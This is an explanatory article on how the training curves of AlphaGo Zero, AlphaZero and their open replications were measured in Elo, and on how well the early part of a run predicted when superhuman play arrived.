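# Training curves of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their open replications as evidence on predictability

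## What a curve of playing strength measures

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are computer programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, without learning from human games. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero two months later, with a fuller AlphaZero paper in December 2018. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, while AlphaZero also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Each program began with random moves and within hours or days was beating programs that had already reached or passed the level of human champions.

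The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers chart playing strength against training. Volunteers and other companies later repeated the work in the open, in projects such as Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, and published their own charts. The charts follow programs from no skill to superhuman skill, so they are a natural test of whether someone who saw only the first part of a run could have predicted when the program would become superhuman. The answer depends a good deal on how the researchers measured strength and what they plotted on the horizontal axis.

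### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero contains a single neural network that takes a board position as input. It outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number *v* that estimates the result on a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to +1 (that player wins). At the start of training the network's weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead procedure guided by the network. Each pass of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation that earlier simulations found after the move. *U* is a bonus, large for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates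 the averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of the visits then becomes its probability in a new list, **π**. This list is usually much better than the network's first proposal because the search has examined what follows from each move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore call the search a "policy improvement operator" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper.

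The program plays a whole game in this way, taking both sides. The game ends with a result *z*, which is +1 or −1, and the system stores every position together with its **π** and *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the following quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The loss has three terms. The first, (*z* − *v*)², penalises the difference between the game's result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and the network's prediction *v*. If the network gave *v* = 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64; for a fully confident wrong prediction it is 4. The middle term compares the probability the network gave each move with the share of visits the search gave it. Suppose the search put 70% of its visits on a move to which the network had given 10%. That move adds −0.7 × ln 0.1, about 1.61, to the loss. If the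 network raises its probability to 70%, the contribution falls to 0.25. The network therefore learns to propose immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), which discourages the network from memorising its games.

Better proposals let the next round of search go further, which improves its output again, and the cycle repeats. The system saves a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps. In AlphaGo Zero, each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far, and only if it won more than 55% of them did it take over generating self-play games. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped that match and always used the latest network.

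The training loss is a poor guide to playing strength because the network has to match a higher standard as the search improves. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports that the part of the loss for predicting the winner dipped early and then stayed flat for the rest of a run that ended at superhuman strength. Researchers therefore measure strength by playing saved checkpoints against each other or against outside programs. The resulting rating applies to a network combined with a fixed amount of search. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but 3,055 when it played the network's top-ranked move without search.

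### Elo points

Those figures are Elo ratings, on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the scale predicts that the stronger player will take a share *p* of the points, with a draw worth half a point to each side:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The formula can be rearranged to convert a match result into a rating difference: *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the rule of thumb that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, which is 91% of the points. University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain where the number 400 comes from. The US Chess Federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a one-class difference to correspond to a score of about 75%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, while exactly 75%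 would need 191 points.

A 60 to 40 result corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's 89 to 11 win over AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program that had beaten top professionals 60 to 0, corresponds to about 363. In chess, Elo gaps look smaller than the play would suggest because draws compress the scale, as the AlphaZero papers acknowledge. AlphaZero's first published match against Stockfish, then a champion chess engine, ended with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a score of 64 out of 100. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) points out that this apparent thrashing amounts to only 100 Elo.

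Any Elo difference calculated from a win rate has an error that depends on the number of games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports 246 wins in 400 games against ELF OpenGo and converts this to a lead of 81 Elo points, plus or minus 36.

The formula gives a lead of 798 points for a 99 to 1 result but an infinite lead for 100 to 0, the score by which AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a paper on the video game StarCraft II, notes the same problem and recommends adding stronger opponents. A player who wins 97% of games on average will win 100 in a row about one time in twenty, so a 100 to 0 result is good evidence of a lead of at least 600 points or so, but little evidence of how much larger the lead is. Rating programs avoid infinite leads by assuming in advance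 that players are fairly close in strength. BayesElo, the free program that DeepMind used for AlphaZero, puts the winner of a single game 82 points ahead and the winner of ten straight games 338 points ahead, according to Coulom's documentation, *Bayesian Elo Rating*.

The 2017 AlphaZero paper writes the winning probability with exp, the exponential function, where the formula above has a power of 10, and keeps the constant 1/400. With exp, a 400-point lead would predict a score of 73% instead of 91%. This is almost certainly a notation error. BayesElo's documentation gives the base-10 formula, and so does *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), on DeepMind's later program MuZero, which describes the same method with the same constant. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which fits base 10 (76%) but not exp (62%).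 AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's, which predicts a score of 87% in base 10 and 69% with exp. AlphaGo Zero scored 89% in their match, which was played at longer thinking times.

Elo ratings also have no fixed zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so someone has to pin the scale to a player of known strength. This complicates any claim that a program is superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tried to place a replica of AlphaZero on the scale of human professionals and, with different anchors, arrived at 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts the top professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. The replica could therefore be slightly better than the best humans or several hundred points worse. One of the anchors was an older Go program, Pachi, rated 1,868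 points below the replica. That gap implies that Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, which is too rare to check by playing a match. Even with a fixed anchor, ratings can shift. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ratings of unchanged players moved significantly when other players joined or left the pool. Overtaking a named program in games against it is therefore a more reliable milestone than passing a particular rating.

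### Chained ratings

Many projects rate each checkpoint only by its games against the one before and add up the differences. In an invented run of eleven checkpoints, each beats its predecessor 60 to 40, a gain of 70.4 Elo points. The ten gains add up to 704 points, which predicts that the last checkpoint would score 98% against the first. If it scored only 75% when the two played, its lead would be 191 points. The sum would then overstate the progress by more than 500 points, even though every match result was correct.

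Elo ratings assume that a single number describes a player's strength, which Coulom calls the system's fundamental assumption. The assumption can fail because a checkpoint can learn to exploit its predecessor's habits, and that skill may help little against anyone else. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) reports a cycle among two variants of AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The variant with a value network won 70% of its games against the variant with a policy network, which beat Zen every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the variant with the value network. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

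Luck also inflates ratings when a project promotes only winners. In a 400-game match, a challenger that is only as strong as the current network will reach a 55% threshold by chance about 2% of the time, and its rating will then rise by at least 35 Elo points without any real improvement. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), on the Go program SAI, reports that ratings from its promotion matches alone have a clear "positive bias". *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found that ratings computed from games during training typically differ greatly from those computed from a tournament among several opponents. Tian and colleagues, who measured the inflation in ELF OpenGo, say that comparing checkpoints at closer intervals tends to inflate the total further.

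Playing every checkpoint against the same fixed set of opponents works only over a limited range of strength. When one side wins every game, the score gives almost no information about how much stronger it is. For a curve that climbs from random to superhuman play, some ratings therefore have to be linked through intermediate opponents, and it matters how many distant pairs also played each other. For AlphaZero, DeepMind ran a tournament among checkpoints and included an outside program (Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, AlphaGo Lee in Go). This is better than a chain of neighbouring checkpoints alone, though the paper does not list the pairings.

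### The horizontal axis

The same run can look sudden or gradual depending on the units of the chart's horizontal axis. The AlphaGo Zero paper used hours and days, while the AlphaZero papers used training steps. Steps are not comparable between the two systems, because one step covered 2,048 positions in AlphaGo Zero and 4,096 in AlphaZero. In the 2017 AlphaZero paper, training ran for 700,000 steps in each of the three games. This took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. The chess run was therefore about twice as long as the Go run when measured in games, but about a quarter as long when measured in hours.

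In the 2017 paper, AlphaZero's Go run passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 steps. The 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports a second run that reached the same milestone after 30 hours and 74,000 steps. The later run took less than half as many steps but nearly four times as many hours. A forecast of the second run based on the first would have been badly wrong on both measures, too high for steps and too low for hours.

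Hours are also misleading because they depend on how many machines ran at once. The first run reached that milestone in 8 hours, but with 5,000 chips playing the games. Multiplying chips by hours gives a fairer comparison, with about 40,000 chip-hours of self-play up to that milestone in the first run and 150,000 in the second. Game counts are misleading when the network grows, because each evaluation then takes more computation. The KataGo paper estimates the computation per evaluation as the number of blocks in the network times the square of its width. SAI's networks grew from 4 blocks of width 128 to 12 blocks of width 256, so by that rule an evaluation late in the run took twelve times as much computation as one at the start. A chart of strength against games played doesn't show this increase. The KataGo paper puts KataGo and its rivals on one chart by converting everything into evaluations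 by a network of one standard size.

A logarithmic compute axis, on which each doubling takes up the same width, changes the shape again. Suppose a program gains 200 points with every doubling of compute, so that the next 200 points always take as much compute as the whole run so far. If it trained for ten days on constant hardware, it would gain about 920 points between the first hour and the end of the first day, and about 660 over the remaining nine days. Its curve would rise steeply and then flatten when plotted against time, and an observer on day two might conclude that the method was nearing its limit. The same results plotted against the logarithm of compute would form a straight line.

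The choice of vertical scale also affects the curve's shape. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a blog post about computer chess, notes that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes identical predictions but turns a straight line into an exponential curve. Whether Elo understates progress is disputed.

### Why a milestone can arrive abruptly

Suppose a program gains exactly 100 Elo points a day and starts 1,000 points below a champion. Nothing in its rating ever speeds up. Its expected share of the points against the champion goes like this:

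| Day | Rating relative to the champion | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6 | −400 | 9% |
| 8 | −200 | 24% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% |
| 14 | +400 | 91% |
| 20 | +1,000 | 99.7% |

For six days the program hardly wins a game against the champion. Over the next eight days its score rises from 9% to 91%, and after that it can rise only a little further. The rating formula alone produces this S-shape. Gaining 100 rating points adds about 14 percentage points to the score when the players are nearly equal, but less than one when the program is 800 points below the champion.

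Headlines make the jump look even sharper, because they report who won the match. In a game without draws, a player with a 45% chance of winning each game has about a 13% chance of winning most of a 100-game match. With a 55% chance per game, that rises to about 82%. Going from 45% to 55% takes a gain of only 70 rating points, or 17 hours at this program's pace.

An observer who tested the program only against the champion would have had almost no evidence of its progress before day six. The rating shows progress earlier because it draws on games against weaker opponents, but any errors in those intermediate comparisons carry into it.

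### Three tests of predictability

"Predictable" can mean several things here, and a run may be predictable in one sense and not in another.

One test of predictability is whether the curves agree when the same program is trained again from different random weights. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero "achieved similar performance in all independent runs". *ShuttleArena* (2026), a much smaller self-play project in simulated badminton, found that individual runs varied. No forecast can be more precise than the spread between runs. When that spread is small, one finished run is a good guide to the next, but the first may still have been impossible to predict.

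A curve of playing strength can also show whether progress is smooth from checkpoint to checkpoint. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training". In *ShuttleArena*, later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, with exceptions. Testing for smoothness requires enough games, and opponents other than the immediate predecessor. If each checkpoint is promoted only for beating the last, a curve based on those results cannot dip. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated three late checkpoints of a chess program in matches of 100 games each against Stockfish. From the first checkpoint to the last, the rating rose 16 points when the program ran 64 searches per move and fell 52 points when it ran 400. Each rating has an error of around 60 points, so these changes are little evidence that the program got stronger or weaker.

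The hardest test, and the most important for forecasting, is whether a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicts the later part. A smooth and repeatable curve can still fail this test because it may bend after the fitted stretch. People also change the settings during a run. AlphaZero's engineers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, three times during a run, and the opening stretch doesn't show what effect a later cut will have. SAI's team cut their learning rate and enlarged the network when progress had nearly stopped. A forecaster therefore needs the training schedule or an earlier run to learn from. SAI's team had an earlier run on a 9 by 9 board, and they used it to decide in advance to stop after 80,000 games without a promotion. They reached that point after 1.4 million games.

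To predict when a program will reach a milestone, a forecaster has to know the milestone's rating on the same scale as the curve. The rating estimates for the AlphaZero replica differed by 639 points. For the imaginary program that gains 100 points a day, an error that large would move the predicted date by more than six days.

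## AlphaGo Zero, October 2017: the three-day and forty-day runs

DeepMind published two training runs of AlphaGo Zero, one lasting three days and the other forty. In the shorter run, the program surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after a day and a half. A DeepMind co-founder had publicly guessed that learning from scratch would take months.

### Expectations before the runs

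AlphaGo Lee learned from human games before it learned from self-play. In March 2016, the morning after it first beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that his team wanted to drop the human games and train the program "literally starting from nothing". Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, quotes his forecast that this would take longer, "maybe a few months", because trial and error is slow when the moves are random. He also said that doing it earlier "wouldn't have made the program stronger".

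The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was more doubtful. Zimmerman's *What next for the computer Go program?* quotes a news report that gives his view that without human games, AlphaGo would probably take much longer to learn and might never beat the best human. After the result came out, one reader recalled guessing anywhere from three months to years.

Some people also expected the training to be unstable. A network that plays only against itself can forget how to handle positions that no longer come up, or learn only how to beat its latest version. When DeepMind's researchers took questions on Reddit in October 2017, one participant wrote that combining deep reinforcement learning with self-play "should be a disaster" without human games to start from. Silver, answering as David_SilverDeepMind, confirmed that the team's first attempts had been "quite unstable" and that they had run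 many experiments before this algorithm worked.

Before the runs, people disagreed about whether the method would work and how long it would take. A training curve can help estimate the time needed only once a run is under way.

### The two runs

Silver and colleagues give these figures for the runs, apart from the last row, which follows from the others:

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
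| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Games per day | 1.6 million | 725,000 |

The longer run produced games at a little under half the pace of the shorter one. Its 40-block network needed about twice as much computation for each evaluation, so if the games were of similar length, the two runs did nearly the same amount of computation per day, probably on similar hardware. In total, the longer run used about twelve times as much self-play computation (six times the games, each needing twice the computation) over thirteen times as many days. Days are therefore an acceptable stand-in for compute when comparing these two runs, though they often aren't for other runs.

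The paper says that 64 GPUs trained the network but doesn't say how many machines played the games. McAllester (2020), in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that the three-day run used about eight years of thinking time, which requires about 1,000 games in progress at any moment. His estimate implies about 130 moves per game. At 200 moves, the figures would be twelve years and 1,500 games. Even on the eight-year estimate, a program playing one game at a time would have needed about four years to play the games from the first 36 hours of the run. The four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) mentioned in many accounts of AlphaGo Zero are the hardware the finished program used in its matches.

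The longer run depended partly on the shorter one, because DeepMind tuned the search settings for the forty-day run with the network from the three-day run. It had tuned the settings for the three-day run with a network from a preliminary run.

Silver and colleagues describe progress as smooth, and readers wanted to know why. One possible explanation was the 55% gate for new checkpoints, which was applied about 700 times in the shorter run. The gate keeps a bad checkpoint from spoiling the training data. But the Reddit participant who had expected a disaster objected that such a gate helps only if the network is already improving steadily, and that it could fail to catch slow decay.

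Thomas Anthony, who was developing a nearly identical method called Expert Iteration, joined the discussion and reported that his training was also very stable. This let him rule out several explanations that didn't apply to his system, including the slow turnover of training data. AlphaGo Zero learned from its latest 500,000 games and replaced only 25,000 of them at a time, whereas Anthony's team discarded the whole dataset every round. He credited the tree search, saying it tends to find the refutation of a weakness in the network's play before the network learns to rely on it. David_SilverDeepMind gave a similar answer. Neither cited an experiment that removed only the search, so the explanation is plausible but was not tested in the paper.

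### Ratings and matches

At the end of the longer run, DeepMind held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Zero came out ahead of its three predecessors:

| Program | Earlier result | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4 to 1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
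| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60 to 0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) | | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

To tie the scale to human players, DeepMind included the results of AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and of AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues write that without these results the ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The upper part of the scale still rests on games between DeepMind's own programs. Silver wrote on Reddit that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three handicap stones and still win, and that AlphaGo Lee could do the same to AlphaGo Fan. He warned against applying this to humans because a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself.

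DeepMind also played two matches of 100 games each, with two hours of thinking time per player. The 20-block version, after 72 hours of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100 to 0, and the 40-block version beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* gives the score against Master as 100 to 0, which was the score against AlphaGo Lee.

### When AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee

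Accounts of when AlphaGo Zero first outperformed AlphaGo Lee differ by a factor of three. According to the paper, it did so "after just 36 hours" in the three-day run.

The other figures mostly come from different events. Within the first 24 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat a network trained on human games, a weaker opponent. After 72 hours it played its match against AlphaGo Lee. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the announcement on DeepMind's website, mentions only that match, and Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* says the program reached AlphaGo Lee's level "by the third day". Some online sources give a figure of 48 hours, but nothing in the paper supports it.

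The 36-hour figure comes from the training curve, for which each version of AlphaGo Zero had 0.4 seconds per move. The paper reports no match at hour 36, so the exact hour depends on the ratings. The 72-hour match is firmer evidence, but AlphaGo Zero was so far ahead by then that the result shows only that it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee by hour 72.

### Human games and network design

To find out how much human games helped, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. This network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of self-play on this hardware.

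The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, matching them in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days and 51.3% for the larger version after forty. Using agreement with professionals as a measure of skill would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win a professional game, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's table (one sentence in the authors' manuscript reverses this comparison).

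Another experiment measured the effect of the network's design separately from the rest of the method. AlphaGo Lee had two networks, one for choosing moves and one for judging positions, and both used an older convolutional design. AlphaGo Zero has a single residual network, in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block. DeepMind trained all four combinations of these choices on the same two million games. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more.

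AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from network design, because all four networks learned from AlphaGo Zero's games rather than AlphaGo Lee's. Still, a gain of about 1,200 points from design alone is large on this scale, and it helps explain why Hassabis's forecast was so inaccurate. He was talking about the AlphaGo algorithm of March 2016, and DeepMind changed the network and the training method before it ran the experiment. An outsider extrapolating from AlphaGo Lee could not have allowed for these unannounced improvements.

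### How the play changed

Silver and colleagues published games from three points in the shorter run. At 3 hours the program played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours its play reflected the fundamentals of which groups of stones would live or die and how to balance influence against territory. The game from hour 70 has several battles at once and a complicated ko fight (a struggle over a position that could otherwise repeat forever). White won that game by half a point.

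A strong Go player watching these games would have had some warning that AlphaGo Zero would pass AlphaGo Lee, but would probably have expected it to take much longer. AlphaGo Zero played a competent game at hour 19 and passed AlphaGo Lee 17 hours later, whereas a human who has just grasped the fundamentals is normally years from professional strength.

The paper also tracks joseki, the standard sequences played in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero found five common human joseki during the three-day run, but the sequences it favoured changed as it trained. Its first games opened in the extreme corner of the board, about the worst place to start. At 10 hours its favoured corner sequence included a weak move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, and it later came to favour a variation that human players had not known.

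AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly while it adopted and dropped individual habits. It would have been hard to predict from the curve which skills it would learn next, and it learned them in a different order from humans. For example, it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

### A forecast from two milestones

Two dates from news reports of the announcement are enough for a simple forecast, made at day 21, of AlphaGo Zero's rating at day 40. AlphaGo Zero had reached AlphaGo Lee's level by day 3, according to Tom's Hardware, and passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Those two programs were rated 3,739 and 4,858 in the tournament, which implies that AlphaGo Zero gained 1,119 points between day 3 and day 21.

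If the program gains the same number of points every day, its rating *R* at day *t* is

$$R(t) = 3739 + 1119 \times \frac{t - 3}{18}$$

This is 62 points a day and gives about 6,040 at day 40. If the program instead gains the same number of points every time the training time doubles, the rating is

$$R(t) = 3739 + 1119 \times \frac{\ln(t/3)}{\ln 7}$$

The rating rises by about 400 points per doubling of training time. Training time slightly less than doubles between day 21 and day 40, so the forecast for day 40 is about 5,230.

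The actual rating was 5,185. The straight line in days overshot it by about 850 points, and the line in log time by about 45. The program would have reached 5,185 on day 26 according to the first line and on day 37 according to the second.

The second forecast looks excellent, but some of that is luck. Two points always fit a two-parameter formula perfectly, so nothing in the data at day 21 favours one formula over the other. The day-3 rating is also doubtful. To have passed AlphaGo Lee by day 3 means only that the program was at least that strong. The 100 to 0 match suggests a lead of at least 600 points, or a rating of about 4,340. Another option is to use the 36 hours from the paper, when the program actually drew level. The forecasts for day 40 then change as follows:

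| First point | Straight line in days | Line in log time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,739 at day 3 | 6,040 | 5,230 |
| 3,739 at 36 hours | 5,950 | 5,130 |
| 4,340 at day 3 | 5,400 | 5,030 |

The line in log time is closer to 5,185 in every row, but only slightly closer with the last and perhaps most realistic starting point, where it is 155 points too low and the straight line is about 220 too high. The inputs also mix results from two systems, since the 36-hour figure, the 100 to 0 match and possibly the day-3 milestone belong to the 20-block network, while the later ratings belong to the 40-block one. The final ratings come from games at five seconds per move, but the training curves used 0.4 seconds.

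In two of the three rows, the program finished above the line in log time. A Go player in Uberdude's forum thread *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) noticed that improvement on DeepMind's chart was slow after about day 15, as he expected, but that the curve seemed to jump at around days 33 and 36. These jumps may have contributed to the higher finish. The published training schedule doesn't explain them, since the last scheduled cut in the learning rate fell at around day 8 if the steps came at an even pace. The jumps could reflect something the network learned or noise in the ratings, and a forecast made at day 21 would not have included them.

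### The first rise to superhuman play

The forecast above starts after AlphaGo Zero had passed AlphaGo Lee, so it covers the part of the curve where progress was slowing. The same formula predicts the first rise badly. The line through days 3 and 21 in log time, extended back to hour 3, gives a rating of about 1,910. Silver and Hassabis's chart puts Crazy Stone, an older Go program, at about 1,900, and programs of that kind had reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo Zero at hour 3 was playing like a beginner, so it must have climbed faster in the first day and a half than the later line implies.

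Running the test forwards gives a similar result. A forecaster at hour 36 who generously rated the program's play at hour 3 as equal to Crazy Stone's would calculate a gain of 1,839 points, or about 510 per doubling of training time. Training time doubles another 4.7 times between hour 36 and day 40, so the forecast for day 40 would be about 6,170, nearly 1,000 points too high. A more realistic beginner's rating for hour 3 would make the forecast higher still. Extrapolating the same 1,839-point gain linearly in hours would give more than 55,000.

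So even the formula that worked fairly well when applied at day 21 would have badly overestimated the final strength if applied at hour 36. The published milestones are also not enough to predict that AlphaGo Zero would take 36 hours to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. A forecaster would have needed ratings from the first day, AlphaGo Lee's rating on the same scale, and some reason to expect a particular curve shape. If training ran at an even pace, the learning rate was first cut at about hour 41, so a forecaster would not have had to account for a change in it before AlphaGo Zero reached that level.

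### What outsiders could not see

Nobody outside DeepMind could have made any of these forecasts at the time. AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and training algorithm but started from human games, beat professionals in January 2017, but DeepMind had not published how it worked. David_SilverDeepMind wrote on Reddit that the AlphaGo Zero paper was submitted to the journal on 7 April. The public saw it more than six months later, when both complete curves appeared on the same day, so some of the surprise in October 2017 came from the publication schedule.

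The paper shows one run of each size, so readers could not tell how much a second run would differ. It mentions a "preliminary run" and a "previous run" without showing their curves, and it omits the unstable attempts that Silver described. DeepMind chose to publish runs that had worked, so the published curves may make self-play training look more predictable than it was. Someone watching one of the earlier attempts might have seen a promising start and then a collapse. DeepMind did not report how often those attempts succeeded, which would have been useful to a forecaster in 2016.

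The published games also leave gaps. DeepMind divided each run into 20 equal periods and released one self-play game by the best player of each period. The three-day run has one game every 3.6 hours, with about ten before the program passed AlphaGo Lee. The forty-day run has one every two days, so the first few games may span almost all of the initial rise in strength.

The longer curve also ends where DeepMind chose to stop training. When a Reddit participant asked why training had stopped at 40 days with the program still improving, Silver answered that it was "a question of people and resources and priorities". The published data do not show how much further the same network could have improved beyond its final rating of 5,185.

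## AlphaZero, 2017 to 2018: three games, and hours on 5,000 chips

DeepMind first described AlphaZero in a preprint, which reported that the chess version overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. During training, 5,000 chips played games in parallel, so those four hours amounted to more than two years of chip time. The peer-reviewed paper of December 2018 gave the same chess figure but described a Go run nine times as long as the preprint's.

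### The curves in the preprint

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with almost the same settings, for 700,000 steps. Silver and colleagues give these figures:

| | Shogi | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program overtaken | Elmo | Stockfish | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it | under 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Training steps by then | 110,000 | 300,000 | 165,000 |
| Length of the whole run | 12 hours | 9 hours | 34 hours |
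| Self-play games in the run | 24 million | 44 million | 21 million |
| Search time per self-play move | 80 ms | 40 ms | 200 ms |

Each run kept a roughly constant pace, so a chart of its progress would have the same shape in hours as in steps. The chess run averaged about 78,000 steps an hour. At that pace, 300,000 steps take 3.9 hours, which fits the reported chess milestone. The shogi and Go milestones fit their runs' average paces equally well.

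The Go run took nearly four times as long as the chess run because its games took longer to produce. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations to choose each move, which took five times as long in Go as in chess. If each of the 5,000 chips played one game at a time, a chess game took less than four seconds and a Go game about 29. That works out to about 92 moves per chess game and 146 per Go game, counting both players' moves, which are realistic lengths.

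The three reference programs were also stronger than human players by different margins. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for the next two decades, so Stockfish was far stronger than any person. The best shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, as had AlphaGo Lee. AlphaZero must have passed the best human chess players before hour four, but the preprint doesn't give the time. The order of the three milestones therefore doesn't show which game was hardest to learn, and it would probably change if the milestone in each game were passing the human champion instead.

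### Ratings at one second per move

DeepMind computed these curves from tournaments in which each player had one second per move, and it fixed the reference program's rating at a publicly available value. A different rating for Stockfish would move the whole chess curve up or down without changing the hour at which AlphaZero passed Stockfish.

The time allowed per move could change that hour. In evaluation games, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second on four TPUs, so each rated move had about 100 times as much search as a move in training. Silver and colleagues tested the finished programs at different speeds and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. If earlier checkpoints behaved the same way, AlphaZero would have overtaken Stockfish before hour four in a tournament at ten seconds per move, and after hour four in a faster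 one.

Draws make the chess curve harder to read. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score was 57.5%, a lead of 52 Elo points. Without the draws, its lead would be 565 points. In shogi, where draws were rare, AlphaZero scored 91% against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. That is about eight times its lead over Stockfish, but because draws reduce the chess lead so much, the ratio doesn't measure AlphaZero's relative progress beyond the two programs.

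Chess ratings may also have a ceiling. Experts generally believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, a program that seldom makes a losing mistake will draw most of its games even against a perfect opponent, so no opponent can earn a rating far above it. A chess training curve would then flatten near the top even if the network were still learning.

The lead over Stockfish also depended on the match conditions. AlphaZero led by 100 points in the preprint's 100-game match and by 52 in the later one. For the first match, DeepMind allowed one minute per move and ran Stockfish on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for stored positions. For the second, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won. If the games were independent, the margins of error are roughly 33 points for the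 first match and 8 for the second, so luck alone would seldom produce so large a difference.

### The Go run that grew from 34 hours to 13 days

The full paper appeared after nearly a year of peer review, according to ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018). The preprint's abstract had included a claim of superhuman play in all three games "within 24 hours". The 2018 paper's abstract omits that claim, and the paper's Go program took 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

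Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list on computer Go, compared the tables of training statistics in the two versions. Those for chess and shogi were identical. The Go run had grown from 34 hours to 13 days and from 21 million games to 140 million, with the number of training steps unchanged. Together with the milestones, the figures look like this:

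| Go run | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 21 million | 140 million |
| Games per training step | 30 | 200 |
| Training steps per hour | 20,600 | 2,240 |
| Steps to overtake AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 74,000 |
| Hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee | 8 | 30 |
| Games by then, at an even pace | 5 million | 15 million |

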